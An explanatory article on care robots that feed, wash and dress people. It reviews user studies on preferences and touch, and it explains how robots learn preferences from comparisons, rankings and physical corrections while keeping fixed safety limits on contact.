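# Care robots that feed, bathe and dress people: learning preferences and keeping contact safe

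## What a care robot does and why it must learn

A care robot helps with the daily care of someone who is disabled, ill or frail. Some care robots only talk, give reminders or keep watch. A physically assistive robot moves objects for the person or touches the person's body, for example by lifting a spoon to the mouth, pulling a sleeve up an arm or wiping skin with a cloth. The care recipient is the person it feeds, washes or dresses. The caregiver is the paid aide or relative who does these tasks now or works alongside the robot to do them.

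Health services call basic self-care tasks "activities of daily living". KFF, in *Who Are Direct Care Workers* (2026), lists eating, bathing and dressing among them, and separates them from "instrumental" activities such as preparing meals, managing medication and housekeeping. The distinction matters for robots because helping someone eat or dress, unlike housekeeping, involves physical contact with a person who may be unable to pull away.

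### Who needs the help, and who gives it

Spinal cord injury, multiple sclerosis, cerebral palsy and stroke can take away the use of the arms, as can amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Frailty in old age can have a similar effect without any single disease causing it. These conditions make different demands on a robot. Someone with a high spinal injury may be unable to lean towards a spoon, while someone with cerebral palsy may move suddenly without meaning to. ALS gets worse, so a setting that suits a person now may be useless a few months later.

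The World Health Organization's baseline report, *Decade of Healthy Ageing* (2021), estimates that more than 142 million older people, 14% of everyone aged 60 and over, cannot meet all their basic daily needs. In the United States, over half of people will need help with at least two activities of daily living at some point after they turn 65, according to federal estimates cited by KFF. Younger people need care too, and over half of those who use long-term care under Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, are under 65. Data on how many people need help with eating are weaker. The University of Washington (2019) puts the number at about 1 million US adults, based on 2010 census data.

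Families do much of this work. According to AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America's 63 million Family Caregivers* (2025), 63 million Americans cared for an adult, or for a child with a complex condition or disability, in the past year. Of these caregivers, 65% help with at least one activity of daily living, but only 11% have had training for such tasks. Nearly a quarter provide care for 40 hours or more a week. Paid help is hard to find and keep. PHI's *Direct Care Workers in the United States* reports that US care workers have median earnings of just under $26,000 a year. It projects 9.7 million job openings between 2024 and 2034, including openings to replace workers who leave.

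In 2026, Kyung Hee University in South Korea surveyed 115 nursing home workers, who rated moving people, for instance from bed to wheelchair, as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100 (The Korea Daily, *Care Robots*, 2026). Caregivers may therefore want a machine for this more than for feeding, washing or dressing. A feeding robot doesn't help with moving people, so the case for it rests more on the caregiver's time and on the care recipient's wish to eat without waiting for somebody.

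### What the machines do now

Most care robots in use today do not touch anyone. This includes humanoids, which get the most attention. The Japanese company donut robotics has had its two-legged robot "cinnamon", about 170 cm tall, on trial in a nursing home since July 2026. In a press release that APOC Wire carried as *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), the company and the home's operator say the robot's patrol function is finished and its help with residents' call buttons is still to be developed. They do not mention feeding, washing or dressing. O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, also worries that a humanoid can trip and fall on someone who cannot get out of the way.

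Mobile manipulators are simpler and consist of a wheeled base with one or two arms. The best known in home care is Stretch, from the US company Hello Robot, a thin mast on wheels with a single telescoping arm. The current model, Stretch 4, costs $29,950 and weighs 46 kg, according to Hello Robot's *Meet Stretch 4*. It mostly fetches, carries and holds things. For example, it can bring a water bottle and hold it while a person drinks through a straw. In one New Hampshire home that O'Brien visited, it does less but is still useful. It prompts Brian Marquis, who has a brain injury and dementia, to exercise, drink and wash. "I can't remember to wash my face and my armpits," he told O'Brien. He does the washing himself. In its launch announcement, Hello Robot also describes pilots in which people with severe impairments use a phone app to steer the robot and feed themselves, so Stretch sometimes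 works at the face.

Feeding robots are the only physically assistive robots on general sale designed to bring something to the body. Obi, made in the United States, is a small tabletop arm with a spoon. The care recipient controls it with switches, and a caregiver sets where the spoon should stop by moving the arm there by hand. The British Neater Eater Robotic uses a touchscreen or plug-in switches, and Neater's instructions describe a menu for setting the mouth position. Sales are low. Wright State University reports that nearly 1,000 Obi devices have shipped, with sales in 20 countries.

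These feeders stop at a preset point, and the person leans forward to take the food. Researchers call the whole movement from plate to person bite transfer. They distinguish outside-mouth transfer, which ends in front of the lips, from inside-mouth transfer. Stopping outside the mouth is a sensible precaution, since the person makes the contact and can break it off. But it excludes some of the people who most need feeding. Stanford Engineering points out in *Building a precise assistive-feeding robot that can handle any meal* that people with very limited movement may be unable to reach the food.

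The JACO, a wheelchair-mounted arm already on sale, is a general-purpose arm that its user controls manually to open doors, pick things up or eat. Researchers have added automatic feeding to such arms. The Assistive Dexterous Arm (ADA), which the University of Washington (2025) has developed over about a decade, clamps to a wheelchair or a hospital table. The care recipient picks each bite in a web app and the arm brings it. ADA is a research system, as are the robots that go beyond feeding. At a forum in Seoul in October 2026, Tamon Miyake of Waseda University presented humanoids that change a person's posture and help with dressing.

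### One bite, from plate to mouth

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that delivers spoonfuls of food, such as yogurt, inside the mouth. It uses a PR2, a large two-armed research robot on wheels, which holds the bowl in one hand and the spoon in the other. The care recipient gives three commands by clicking on a screen, with a finger or with a tracker that follows the head or eyes.

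The first command is to scoop. A camera on the robot's head finds the highest point of the food, and the arm takes a spoonful there. The person chooses which food to eat, how much of it, and which of five utensils to use. Other choices at this stage depend more on the food than on the eater. The Stanford group, for example, wrote an algorithm that combines vision and touch to work out the angle and speed at which a fork should enter a given item. A failed scoop at this stage leaves the spoon empty but can't hurt anyone.

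The second command, which the person can skip, makes the robot wipe the spoon against a bar on the bowl. If the spoon isn't wiped, yogurt drips on the chin, which some people will mind much more than others.

Then comes delivery. The person clicks again and turns towards a camera on the robot's wrist. From the picture the software estimates where the mouth is and how it is tilted, and the arm carries the spoon there, puts it in and draws it back. Almost every choice that makes a meal pleasant or unpleasant falls within these few seconds:

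- how fast the spoon approaches, and whether it comes from straight ahead or from the side;
- the angle at which it enters, and how far in it goes;
- how long it rests there before it withdraws;
- what starts the movement, which here is a click but could be an open mouth or a nod. Someone in the middle of a conversation may not want a loaded spoon waiting at their lips.

The dangerous moments in feeding come as the spoon approaches, enters and leaves the mouth. During the approach, it can hit a cheek or an eye if the robot's estimate of the mouth's position is wrong or the person turns their head. Inside the mouth, it can press on the teeth, gums or palate, and a cough or spasm can drive the head against it even if the arm moves carefully. On the way out, it can drag against the upper teeth.

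Robots detect such trouble mainly with three kinds of sensor. A camera, often one that also measures distance, shows where the food and the face are. A force/torque sensor, usually at the robot's wrist, measures how hard the utensil is pushing or twisting and in which direction. A touch sensor, a patch of artificial skin on the robot's surface, registers where something is pressing on it. Park and colleagues used all of these along with microphones and readings from the joints and motors, and their software checked for any departure from the pattern of a normal delivery. They also used compliant control, which lets the arm give way like a spring when pushed. This matters because a sensor can detect a collision only once it has begun.

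Controlling the robot also takes effort. At two clicks a spoonful, a bowl of twenty spoonfuls takes forty clicks, which is hard work for someone who points with their head. Researchers often measure this effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration.

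### Preferences and safety limits

The choices in that list are preferences, meaning how a person wants a task done when there is more than one safe way to do it. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of one person who wants a robot to hand over an object as quickly as possible and another who wants it to move cautiously. Neither person is mistaken, so engineers cannot choose one speed that is right for both.

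A safety limit is a bound that the robot may not cross, whatever the person prefers. One example is a maximum force against the body, which engineers set from evidence on pain and injury. Speed can be limited too. The care recipient should be free to choose any speed at which a spoon that hits their lip does no harm, but the robot should not go faster than that, even if they want a quicker meal. The limit can vary with the person's body, since thin, fragile skin tolerates less than healthy skin does.

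Preferences and safety requirements are easy to confuse in practice. A person who says "Don't put the spoon in so far" may find it uncomfortable, or may gag or bite down by reflex. In the second case the robot needs a stricter limit, and a system that records the request as only a preference could later override it in favor of something else.

There is a similar gap between physical safety, meaning how unlikely injury is, and perceived safety, meaning how safe a person feels. The best recent figures on a marketed feeder cover both. *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, 2026) describes a one-week trial of the latest Obi, run by its manufacturer. Most participants were people with severe impairments in both arms or their caregivers. Users reported feeling safe, which is good evidence of perceived safety. No adverse events occurred, but this is weaker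 evidence of physical safety than it looks. Fifteen care recipients ate at least five meals each, and by the usual statistical rule of thumb, 75 meals without harm are still compatible with a true rate as high as about one incident in 25 meals. Fairman also reports no adverse events for Obi in the major regulatory databases, which is reassuring, though these databases include only incidents that someone reported.

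People can also fear a robot that is safe. In a second Kyung Hee survey, of 104 people aged 65 or over living in the community, 31.7% named robots touching their body as a concern. Few of them can have been touched by a robot, so the figure doesn't measure danger. The fear still matters, because a person who is afraid of the arm may tense up or turn away as it approaches, or may refuse to use it. Some features can both make the robot safer and reduce fear. ADA, for example, has a button that stops the arm at once, which can prevent an injury and also lets the person know they can stop the arm.

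### Why fixed settings are not enough

A manufacturer could handle preferences by offering a menu of settings, roughly as the feeders on sale do. Rainbolt and Sathanur (2026), who work on spoon-feeding for ADA, say that many commercial feeders are less adjustable to a person's preferences than their own system. They have an interest in saying so, but the account of the feeders' preset positions supports their claim.

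Longer menus would help only up to a point, because what suits a person also depends on the place and the moment. Jonathan Ko, a community researcher (a team member with a disability) on the ADA project, used the arm at home for ten meals over five days. He ate while watching television in low light and while working in bed, and the default settings didn't suit these conditions. He got through every meal because he could change how the arm behaved. Ko knew the system well, but most care recipients will not, and Dennler and colleagues note that many people lack the expertise to specify a robot's movements formally. They can tell that the spoon came in too steeply, but can't be expected to say by how many degrees.

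So the robot has to work out the settings from things people can readily do: choosing the better of two movements, pushing the arm aside, or saying what was wrong, as users of the Cornell feeding system FEAST can. The robot shouldn't make these choices alone, since Dennler and colleagues also cite studies in which people felt that fully autonomous assistance reduced their agency. What it learns is an estimate, based on a handful of answers from a person who may be tired or may have changed their mind since yesterday. A wrong estimate of how someone likes their yogurt should lead to nothing worse than an awkward mouthful, so the limit on force has to hold even when the robot has learned the wrong preference.

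## What people want from a robot that touches them

Before building FEAST, a Cornell team held video calls with 21 people who need help with eating to ask what they would want from a feeding robot (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025). Two of them were community researchers on the project. The other 19 lived across the United States, were between 20 and 62 years old, and had conditions such as cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis, muscular dystrophy and spinal cord injury. Caregivers could join. In each 90-minute session, the researchers showed short videos of a robot feeding people, then asked what the robot would need to do to suit the person's abilities, habits and usual places to eat. In one sequence, the robot failed to feed someone who could barely move their neck, then succeeded by putting the food inside the mouth.

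The team sorted the answers into 46 types of request in seven categories:

| Category | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mealtime tasks | 8 | drinking, wiping the mouth, keeping food warm |
| Signals from person to robot | 7 | voice, button, eye gaze, a gesture of one's own |
| Signals from robot to person | 4 | speech, beeps, a light |
| Hardware | 4 | a smaller utensil tip, mounting on a wheelchair |
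| Picking up food | 8 | size of the bite, choice of each piece |
| Bite transfer | 6 | distance from the lips, how far the utensil goes in |
| Miscellaneous | 9 | speed, keeping out of the line of sight, remembering preferences |

Only two of the six types under bite transfer concern where the utensil goes. The other four cover how the robot signals that it is about to approach, how the person signals that they are ready, how the person knows they can take the bite, and how the robot can tell that they have finished. The researchers drew up these types themselves, and the number of types doesn't measure how many people wanted each one. Still, the list suggests that timing matters as well as where the utensil goes.

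Requests of the same type often conflicted. One person wanted the robot to be "as fast as it could go", except in the last moments before the arm reached the head. Another said, "I have a trach and have to eat slowly." (A trach, or tracheostomy, is an opening in the front of the neck through which a person breathes.) The second person was talking about the pace of the meal, which is not the same as the speed of the arm. A single medium "speed" setting would suit neither person, but separate settings for arm speed and meal pace might suit both, because the arm could move briskly between plate and face and then wait as long as necessary before the next bite.

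What one person wants also changes with the situation and over time. Participants thought a button might work better than speech while they were watching television, and wanted the arm to withdraw right after each bite when they had company. Some expected to change how they controlled the robot during the day, depending on their energy. One said that the robot would need updating "with the progression of the disease". A community researcher with a spinal cord injury wanted to ask for food at social meals by holding his mouth open for several seconds, because a detector that reacted to any open mouth would respond whenever he talked.

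FEAST can now meet 36 of the 46 types of request, but it doesn't learn preferences over the long term, and neither do the two research systems that Jenamani and colleagues compared it with. The list of requests may also miss things that matter to frail older people, because the 19 recruits interviewed judged this robot from videos and none of them was over 62.

### Sorting preferences

A robot's software needs a way to organise these preferences. In 2017 Canal, Alenyà and Torras proposed a scheme for feeding, dressing and similar tasks in *A Taxonomy of Preferences for Physically Assistive Robots*. They based it on their own experience and intuition and on comments from health workers and potential users. The scheme mainly separates what the robot does from how it does it. In their example of fitting a shoe, the robot has three ways of putting the shoe on and two ways of letting go, and it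 may or may not announce itself first. "Decision-making" preferences determine which of these actions it takes, including how much it tells the person, how much it asks, and whether it may request that they move. "Configuration" preferences set the details of the chosen action, such as speed, force, distance and how long a foot is held in the air, as well as the robot's social manner.

In this scheme, a preference can be global, applying to every task, or specific to one task, and a task-specific preference overrides a global one if they conflict. Circumstances such as the time of day, the room or who else is present can modify either kind. The example is Aunt Mery, a fictional 80-year-old with back pain and a healing fracture in her right arm. She likes the robot to move at medium speed, but slowly when she eats in the morning. She can keep a foot raised for 30 seconds when she is alone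 with the robot, and for a minute if a relative is helping. When the robot puts her coat on, it can use normal force except on her injured arm.

Canal and colleagues deliberately leave safety out of the scheme because they think the robot should be safe as delivered, with no way for the user to change the safety level. But they include impairments, reasoning that someone who cannot move their right arm will "prefer" not to use it. This blurs the line between a preference and a safety limit. *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021) describes a later experiment by the same group, in which the planner incurred a penalty for ignoring a preference but could still ignore it. That is acceptable for a preference like Aunt Mery's for slow breakfasts, but the planner should not be able to ignore her fracture.

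### How much to leave to the robot

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested whether people want a robot to do as much as possible, which would spare them the effort of making decisions. Ten wheelchair users aged 28 to 57 ate pieces of fruit from the ADA robot arm. The arm moved by itself in every version. In the low-autonomy version, the person chose how the fork should enter the fruit, at what angle it should reach the mouth, and when it should arrive. Three other versions each automated one of those choices. Participants tried each of these three twice, once with a deliberate error from which the robot recovered after one try.

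Participants agreed that the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully automatic one they had used earlier. But they showed no clear preference for handing any single choice over to the robot, perhaps because automating one step did little to reduce the effort. The differences between versions were not statistically significant, either for these ten participants or for eight more people who watched on video. Samples this small could easily miss a real difference, so the results don't show that people are indifferent, though they do count against a strong, general wish for more autonomy in the robot.

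The six participants with the most limited movement rated their control over the meal significantly higher than the other four did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people who can move more expect more of a robot. Expectations may also depend on what else people have available. One participant, who already had a robot arm that he steered manually, said that getting a piece of fruit to his mouth with it would take him about 45 minutes, while the average trial in the study took a minute and a half.

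On average, participants said they would tolerate errors about 30% of the time when the robot picked up food and 25% of the time when it brought food to the mouth. Nobody noticed the timing error, in which the arm started five seconds late. The tolerance figures apply to staged mistakes that the robot quickly corrected, so they don't show that people would tolerate a fork hitting their cheek.

The same ten people also tried the fully automatic version, both alone and with a caregiver who ate and chatted with them. They rated voice control well above a web page when alone, but generally rated the web page higher in company. The arm's speed made no significant difference, though people tended to feel safer with the faster arm when alone and the slower arm in company, possibly because someone who is talking isn't watching the arm.

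People want to make some decisions themselves and leave others to the robot, so autonomy needs more than one setting. In *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts*, Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who rely on caregivers to eat. Most disliked the idea of a robot deciding when to offer a bite or what they should eat, but one wanted to issue a single command and leave everything except the robot's speed to the robot. The project's community researcher was happy for the robot to do "a lot of the thinking", so long as he chose the food. In the FEAST interviews, one person wanted the robot to pick the bites at social meals, while another said that pressing a switch and then waiting made them feel "no longer in control".

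In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026), six people who need help with eating described an ideal restaurant meal with a robot, and an image generator turned their descriptions into storyboards. Nobody ate with a robot, so the results reflect what participants imagined they would want. They saw the robot as an extension of their own body and wanted it to raise a glass for a toast only when told to. They wanted it to signal with a light or a sound before it moved. They also wanted it to learn their needs, such as how small to cut their food, but not their disabilities.

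That last wish is hard to grant in full, because participants also expected the robot to assess how they were doing. One pointed out that his companions can tell he is tired when his hand gets shakier. A camera that can pick up a tremor is recording evidence of a disability. Kashyap and colleagues recommend that robots respond to visible symptoms, or to what the person chooses to tell them, without inferring a diagnosis. The 2017 taxonomy, by contrast, has entries for cognitive and motor impairments. Often the robot could store only the practical consequence, such as an instruction to start with the right sleeve and pull gently, without recording that the arm is broken.

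### Being touched by a machine

In a 2021 experiment, Canal and colleagues asked people what they wanted from a robot and then had it make contact with them. Robot arms brought an empty spoon to their mouths, fitted a shoe and put a loose, sleeved garment on them. The 30 volunteers were able-bodied, aged 20 to 39 and mostly men. Before each task, they chose settings such as the robot's speed, how much it should talk and how close the spoon should come. The robot then did the task twice. For two of the three tasks, one run followed the person's choices and the other went against them. For the remaining task, neither run followed them.

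Volunteers correctly identified which run, if any, had used their preferences 72% of the time, compared with about a third expected from guessing. They did worst on feeding, at 67%. The researchers had kept the speed differences smaller in that task for safety, and they suspect that nerves also distracted people. Volunteers tended to agree that the robot was more pleasant when it used their preferences, with an average agreement of 4.0 out of 5 when one run had done so and 3.3 when neither had. But they were rating that exact statement on a questionnaire, which invites agreement, and the effect was significant for the shoe and the garment but not for feeding.

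The researchers argue that if people who can dodge the arm reject it, people who depend on it probably will too. This is reasonable, but if the first group accepts the arm, the second still may not. Someone who can pull away at any moment may enjoy a touch that would frighten a person who can't.

A person who can't pull away can become afraid well before the robot touches them. Rainbolt and colleagues interviewed a community researcher with quadriplegia, who found forks "a lot scarier" than spoons because of the points coming at his face. When he watched videos of the arm moving oddly, such as rising overhead, he said he would have hit the stop switch immediately. He would need the arm to follow a predictable path to feel safe.

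Being fed by a robot may also be easier in some ways than being fed by a person. One man in the study by Nanavati and colleagues felt pressure to swallow faster when his mother fed him, and didn't think he would feel that with a robot. The community researcher, who had refused to let anyone except his mother feed him, said that with a robot "it would be me feeding me".

People may feel differently about more intimate care. Canal and colleagues cite a questionnaire study in which 21 older adults preferred robot help with tasks such as housekeeping and medication reminders, and were less open to help with shaving or hairdressing. Those tasks involve blades near the head, so the participants may have been reluctant because of the danger as much as the touch. None of the experiments described here involved nakedness, as washing does, so people's willingness to let a robot help with a jacket is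 poor evidence that they would let it help in the shower.

### When someone else answers

People other than the care recipient usually have a say too. In *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults*, Stegner, Senft and Mutlu (2023) drew on two field studies to list what matters when designing a robot for a senior living facility. The list includes the resident, the robot, care partners, the facility and external circumstances.

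Caregivers can have good reasons to want something different from what the care recipient wants. A caregiver who has to change a stained shirt may want the robot to wipe the spoon on the bowl before every mouthful. The community researcher whom Rainbolt and colleagues interviewed disliked that idea because it would make each bite take longer. If both ways are safe and the care recipient can say which they want, their answer should decide it, because it is their meal and the caregiver would only have some extra laundry. A caregiver has a stronger claim if the recipient's choice would add an hour to the caregiver's working day. The two of them should negotiate that themselves, and the robot shouldn't settle it by learning an average of their preferences.

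Learning a person's preferences is harder when their answers are difficult to understand. Their speech may be unclear, or dementia may leave them unable to follow a question about two ways of moving a spoon. A relative or caregiver can then answer as a proxy.

Proxies often know the person very well, which is a good reason to rely on them. One participant in the study by Nanavati and colleagues, an 18-year-old with cerebral palsy, had difficulty speaking, and his parent sometimes clarified what he had said. A participant in the restaurant study thought that an aide who knew someone's history could correct the robot or "better interpret what the person meant". Without a proxy, the care recipient still isn't in charge, because the robot uses default settings chosen by an engineer who has never met them.

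However, caregivers don't always feed people the way they want, even when those people can speak. Nanavati and colleagues heard that some caregivers feed too fast and others too slowly, and that some offer bites large enough to choke on while others cut the food far too small. This variation suggests that caregivers don't reliably know what a person wants, though haste and inexperience may explain some of it. A robot could also make a proxy's mistake last beyond one meal, because a poorly chosen setting stays in effect until somebody changes it, and a person who can't complain in words will struggle to get it changed.

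How far a proxy's answer can be trusted depends largely on whether the care recipient can check it. The young man with cerebral palsy could presumably object if his parent got something wrong, but someone with advanced dementia may not be able to. The feeding interviews provide no direct evidence on this, because they relied on people who could discuss videos or storyboards of a robot.

A cautious approach would let a proxy choose settings but not consent to touch on the person's behalf. If a daughter reports that her father likes to eat slowly, the robot could start at a slow pace. But if he shuts his mouth or turns away when the spoon arrives, the robot should stop, whatever she has chosen. One FEAST participant similarly asked, for safety reasons, that the robot not try to feed them when they had turned to look elsewhere. The robot will sometimes withhold food the person wanted, because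 a closed mouth can mean confusion and a head can turn in a spasm. A caregiver can correct that mistake by offering the food again, whereas forcing a mouthful or a wash on someone who is trying to refuse can't be undone.

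## Learning from comparisons, ratings and physical corrections

The robot's software has to infer a person's preference from their reaction, whether they pick the better of two movements, rate one or push the arm aside.

### Turning a preference into numbers

Engineers usually write a preference as a reward function, a formula that scores robot behaviour by how well it matches what a person wants. The software first describes each movement with a few measurements, known as features. For a spoon, these might be how fast it approaches and how far from the lips it stops. The software multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

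R = (weight on speed × speed) + (weight on distance × distance) + ...

The features are the same for everyone, but the weights differ from person to person, so learning someone's preferences means estimating their weights. For example, someone who likes a quick delivery has a positive weight on speed, and someone who finds it alarming has a negative one.

Dennler and colleagues consider a weighted sum of features reasonable because the features can be as complicated as necessary. But someone has to choose them well. If the only speed feature is raw speed, the score can only rise or only fall as the arm gets faster, so it can't represent someone who likes a medium pace. An engineer can fix that by adding a feature for how close the speed is to medium. It is worse to have no feature at all for something a person cares about. If no feature records which side the spoon comes from, the robot will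 never learn that a person wants it from the left, however many questions they answer.

The software also needs to allow for mistakes, because people get distracted, press the wrong button or can't see much difference between two movements. The standard choice model gives the probability that a person picks movement A over movement B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. It climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows but never reaches it, so one odd answer can't rule anything out. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes an optional number for how consistently a particular person chooses. That would be useful for someone who often hits the wrong switch, because the robot should give each of their answers less weight.

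### What one answer is worth

Suppose a robot shows a care recipient two spoon deliveries that differ only in speed. On a speed feature from 0 to 1, the faster one scores 0.8 and the slower one 0.3. The robot has only two hypotheses, that the person likes speed or that they are cautious, and gives each a probability of 0.5.

| | If the person likes it fast | If the person is cautious |
|---|---|---|
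| Weight on speed | +2 | −4 |
| Reward of the faster movement minus reward of the slower | +1 | −2 |
| Probability of choosing the faster movement | 0.73 | 0.12 |

If the person chooses the faster movement, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of "fast". It is the share of that answer's total probability that comes from the "fast" hypothesis:

(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.86

If they choose the slower movement, the probability of "fast" falls to 0.23 instead.

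We can measure the value of the question in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For two hypotheses with probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The robot starts with exactly 1 bit of uncertainty. A belief of 0.86 leaves about 0.58 bits of uncertainty, and a belief of 0.23 leaves about 0.78. The average of these, weighted by how likely each answer is, comes to 0.70, so the question removes about 0.30 bits on average.

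An answer with two options supplies at most 1 bit of information, and this one supplies less than a third of that because either kind of person will sometimes pick the "wrong" movement. Allowing for such choices also limits the effect of a mistake. If the same person sees the same pair again and now picks the slower movement, the belief in "fast" drops from 0.86 to 0.65, so the robot still leans the same way. However, the calculation treats the two answers as independent evidence, and someone who misunderstood the question the first time may well misunderstand it again.

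### Choosing the next question

Each answer gives the robot only 0.30 bits of information, so the choice of questions matters. In active learning, the software chooses them. The method in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) starts with the whole range of weights a person might have. It estimates how much of that range the answer to each possible question would rule out, then asks the question that would rule out the most. In simulated driving, it found the right reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively.

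However, the measure has a flaw. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical movements gets the highest possible score. It gives higher scores to questions whose answers are hard to predict, and nobody can predict which of two identical movements a person will choose. In practice the search usually settles on another pair, but that pair can still be very hard to choose between. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot asking whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

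Their alternative is to choose the question that removes the most bits, as calculated above. The same 0.30 bits can also be worked out by another route:

information gained = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty when answering

In the spoon example, the robot's uncertainty about which movement the person will choose is 0.98 bits, close to the maximum of 1. Knowing whether the person was fast or cautious would still leave 0.68 bits on average, because people choose inconsistently. The difference, 0.30 bits, is how much the robot can expect to learn from the answer. For two identical movements, both values are 1 bit, so the robot would learn nothing and never asks. The best questions are easy for the person to answer but have answers the robot can't predict.

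Bıyık and colleagues tried both methods on people, 15 using simulations and 12 using a real one-armed mobile robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants found the information-based questions easier to answer. Those using simulations also saw the final result of each method, and they preferred what the information-based one had learned. None of the tasks involved touching a person, but a method that avoids asking people to choose between nearly identical options should suit care recipients at least as well as it suits anyone else.

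Two smaller additions would also help them. One is an "about equal" button, which reduced wrong answers in the simulations. The other is a stopping rule that gives each question a penalty, measured in bits, for the effort of answering. The robot stops asking when no question would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. In the spoon example, after the person has chosen the faster movement once, repeating the question would provide only 0.14 bits. If the penalty is 0.2 bits, the robot should ask once and then get on with the meal. The penalty should be higher for someone who answers by moving a pointer with their head. The mathematics doesn't determine how many bits a tiring minute is worth, so someone has to decide, preferably the person answering the questions.

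A robot can also learn more from each question by asking for a reason. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added questions about features to ordinary comparisons and found that this gathered information faster. A care recipient who prefers the second spoonful could add that the angle mattered, so the robot would not need several more spoonfuls to find that out.

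### Proposals that get better as the person answers

When a robot chooses questions purely for information, it tends to show people mediocre movements once it has nearly worked out what they want. The most informative movements to compare are those it currently scores as equal, because the person's answer breaks the tie. At this stage, these movements tend to differ in ways the person doesn't much care about. People notice that the proposals aren't improving, even as the robot learns more about their preferences. In feeding, each proposal could involve bringing a spoon to the person's face.

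Dennler and colleagues designed their algorithm, CMA-ES-IG, to avoid this. It builds on CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), an established search method that moves towards whatever has ranked well so far. CMA-ES does show people better and better movements, but they are often so alike that people struggle to rank them. The "IG" stands for information gain. The algorithm works as follows:

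1. The software starts with a cloud of possible movements. The cloud has a centre, which is the current best guess, and a spread in each direction.
2. It draws a large number of movements at random from the cloud.
3. It sorts these into a few groups of similar movements and takes the middle of each group. This step makes the proposals look different from one another.
4. The robot performs the chosen movements, and the person ranks them.
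5. The software updates its estimate of the person's weights by Bayes' rule. It treats a ranking of three as a choice of the best, followed by a choice between the two that remain.
6. It shifts the centre of the cloud towards the movements that ranked highly, and stretches the cloud in directions that look promising.
7. The process repeats until the person is satisfied.

A ranking of three movements has six possible orders, so it can provide up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a pairwise comparison. But the person has to watch and remember three movements instead of two.

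In simulations with 100 artificial users, choosing movements purely for information gave more accurate estimates than the new algorithm, CMA-ES-IG, when there were 4 or 8 features. With 16 or 32 features, CMA-ES-IG was more accurate. It was also faster with 32 features, taking about 5 milliseconds to choose a set of movements, compared with about 6 seconds for the information method. A feeding robot with a handful of settings is closer to the 4- and 8-feature cases, so accuracy alone is a weak reason to use CMA-ES-IG there. The stronger reason is that it proposed better movements on average, regardless of the number of features tested.

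Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 tried all three methods without knowing which was which. They taught a JACO arm how to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a small tabletop robot to gesture. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated how much the robot adapted to them at 5.2 for CMA-ES-IG, 4.7 for plain CMA-ES and 4.5 for the information method. They found CMA-ES-IG easier to use than plain CMA-ES but not significantly easier than the information method. When they ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.5 and the other two each averaged below 1.

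This is good evidence that able-bodied students like teaching a robot this way. The researchers pooled the results for handovers and gestures because the sample was small, so the figures don't isolate the physical task. Participants also ranked movements by dragging boxes across a screen, which many people with impaired arms can't do. Dennler and colleagues suggest testing the method with eye tracking, voice commands and sip-and-puff switches, which a person operates by breathing. The algorithm relied on recordings made in advance, 1,000 of them for the handovers. They mention this as a limitation, but it could be an advantage in care because engineers could check the recordings for dangerous movements before anybody sat in front of the robot.

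### Reading a push on the arm

A person can correct a robot by pushing its arm, which doesn't interrupt the task as comparisons do. Many people would push anyway if a robot brought a cup too close. An ordinary compliant arm gives way but then returns to its planned path, so the person has to push again the next time. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), which extends their 2017 work, argues that the robot should treat a deliberate push as evidence that its reward function is wrong.

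Their method has three stages. First, the software bends the robot's planned path in the direction of the push, smoothly, so that the points before and after it move as well. It takes this bent path as a guess at what the person wanted. Next, it compares the features of the two paths and adjusts the weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

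The number α sets how quickly the robot learns. Say the planned path scores 0.4 for distance from the face, the bent path scores 0.7, and α is 0.5. The weight on distance then goes up by 0.15. Finally, the robot replans the rest of the movement with the new weights. Because the correction changes the weights and not just the path, it also affects how the robot moves later. In one of the paper's illustrations, a person pushes the robot away from one obstacle, and the robot then keeps clear of the next one too.

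Ten people from a university community tried this with a JACO arm that was carrying a cup badly, for example tilted or too high. They used less force and spent less time correcting the learning arm than an arm that only gave way when pushed. They rated the learning arm 5.1 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.7 for the other arm. They did not find it any more predictable, and one remarked that after a hard push it would "fall into another mode". That would bother a person who can't feel safe without knowing where the arm is going. The researchers had told participants what the correct movement was, so the experiment shows that people can teach a robot an assigned goal but doesn't test whether they can teach it a preference of their own.

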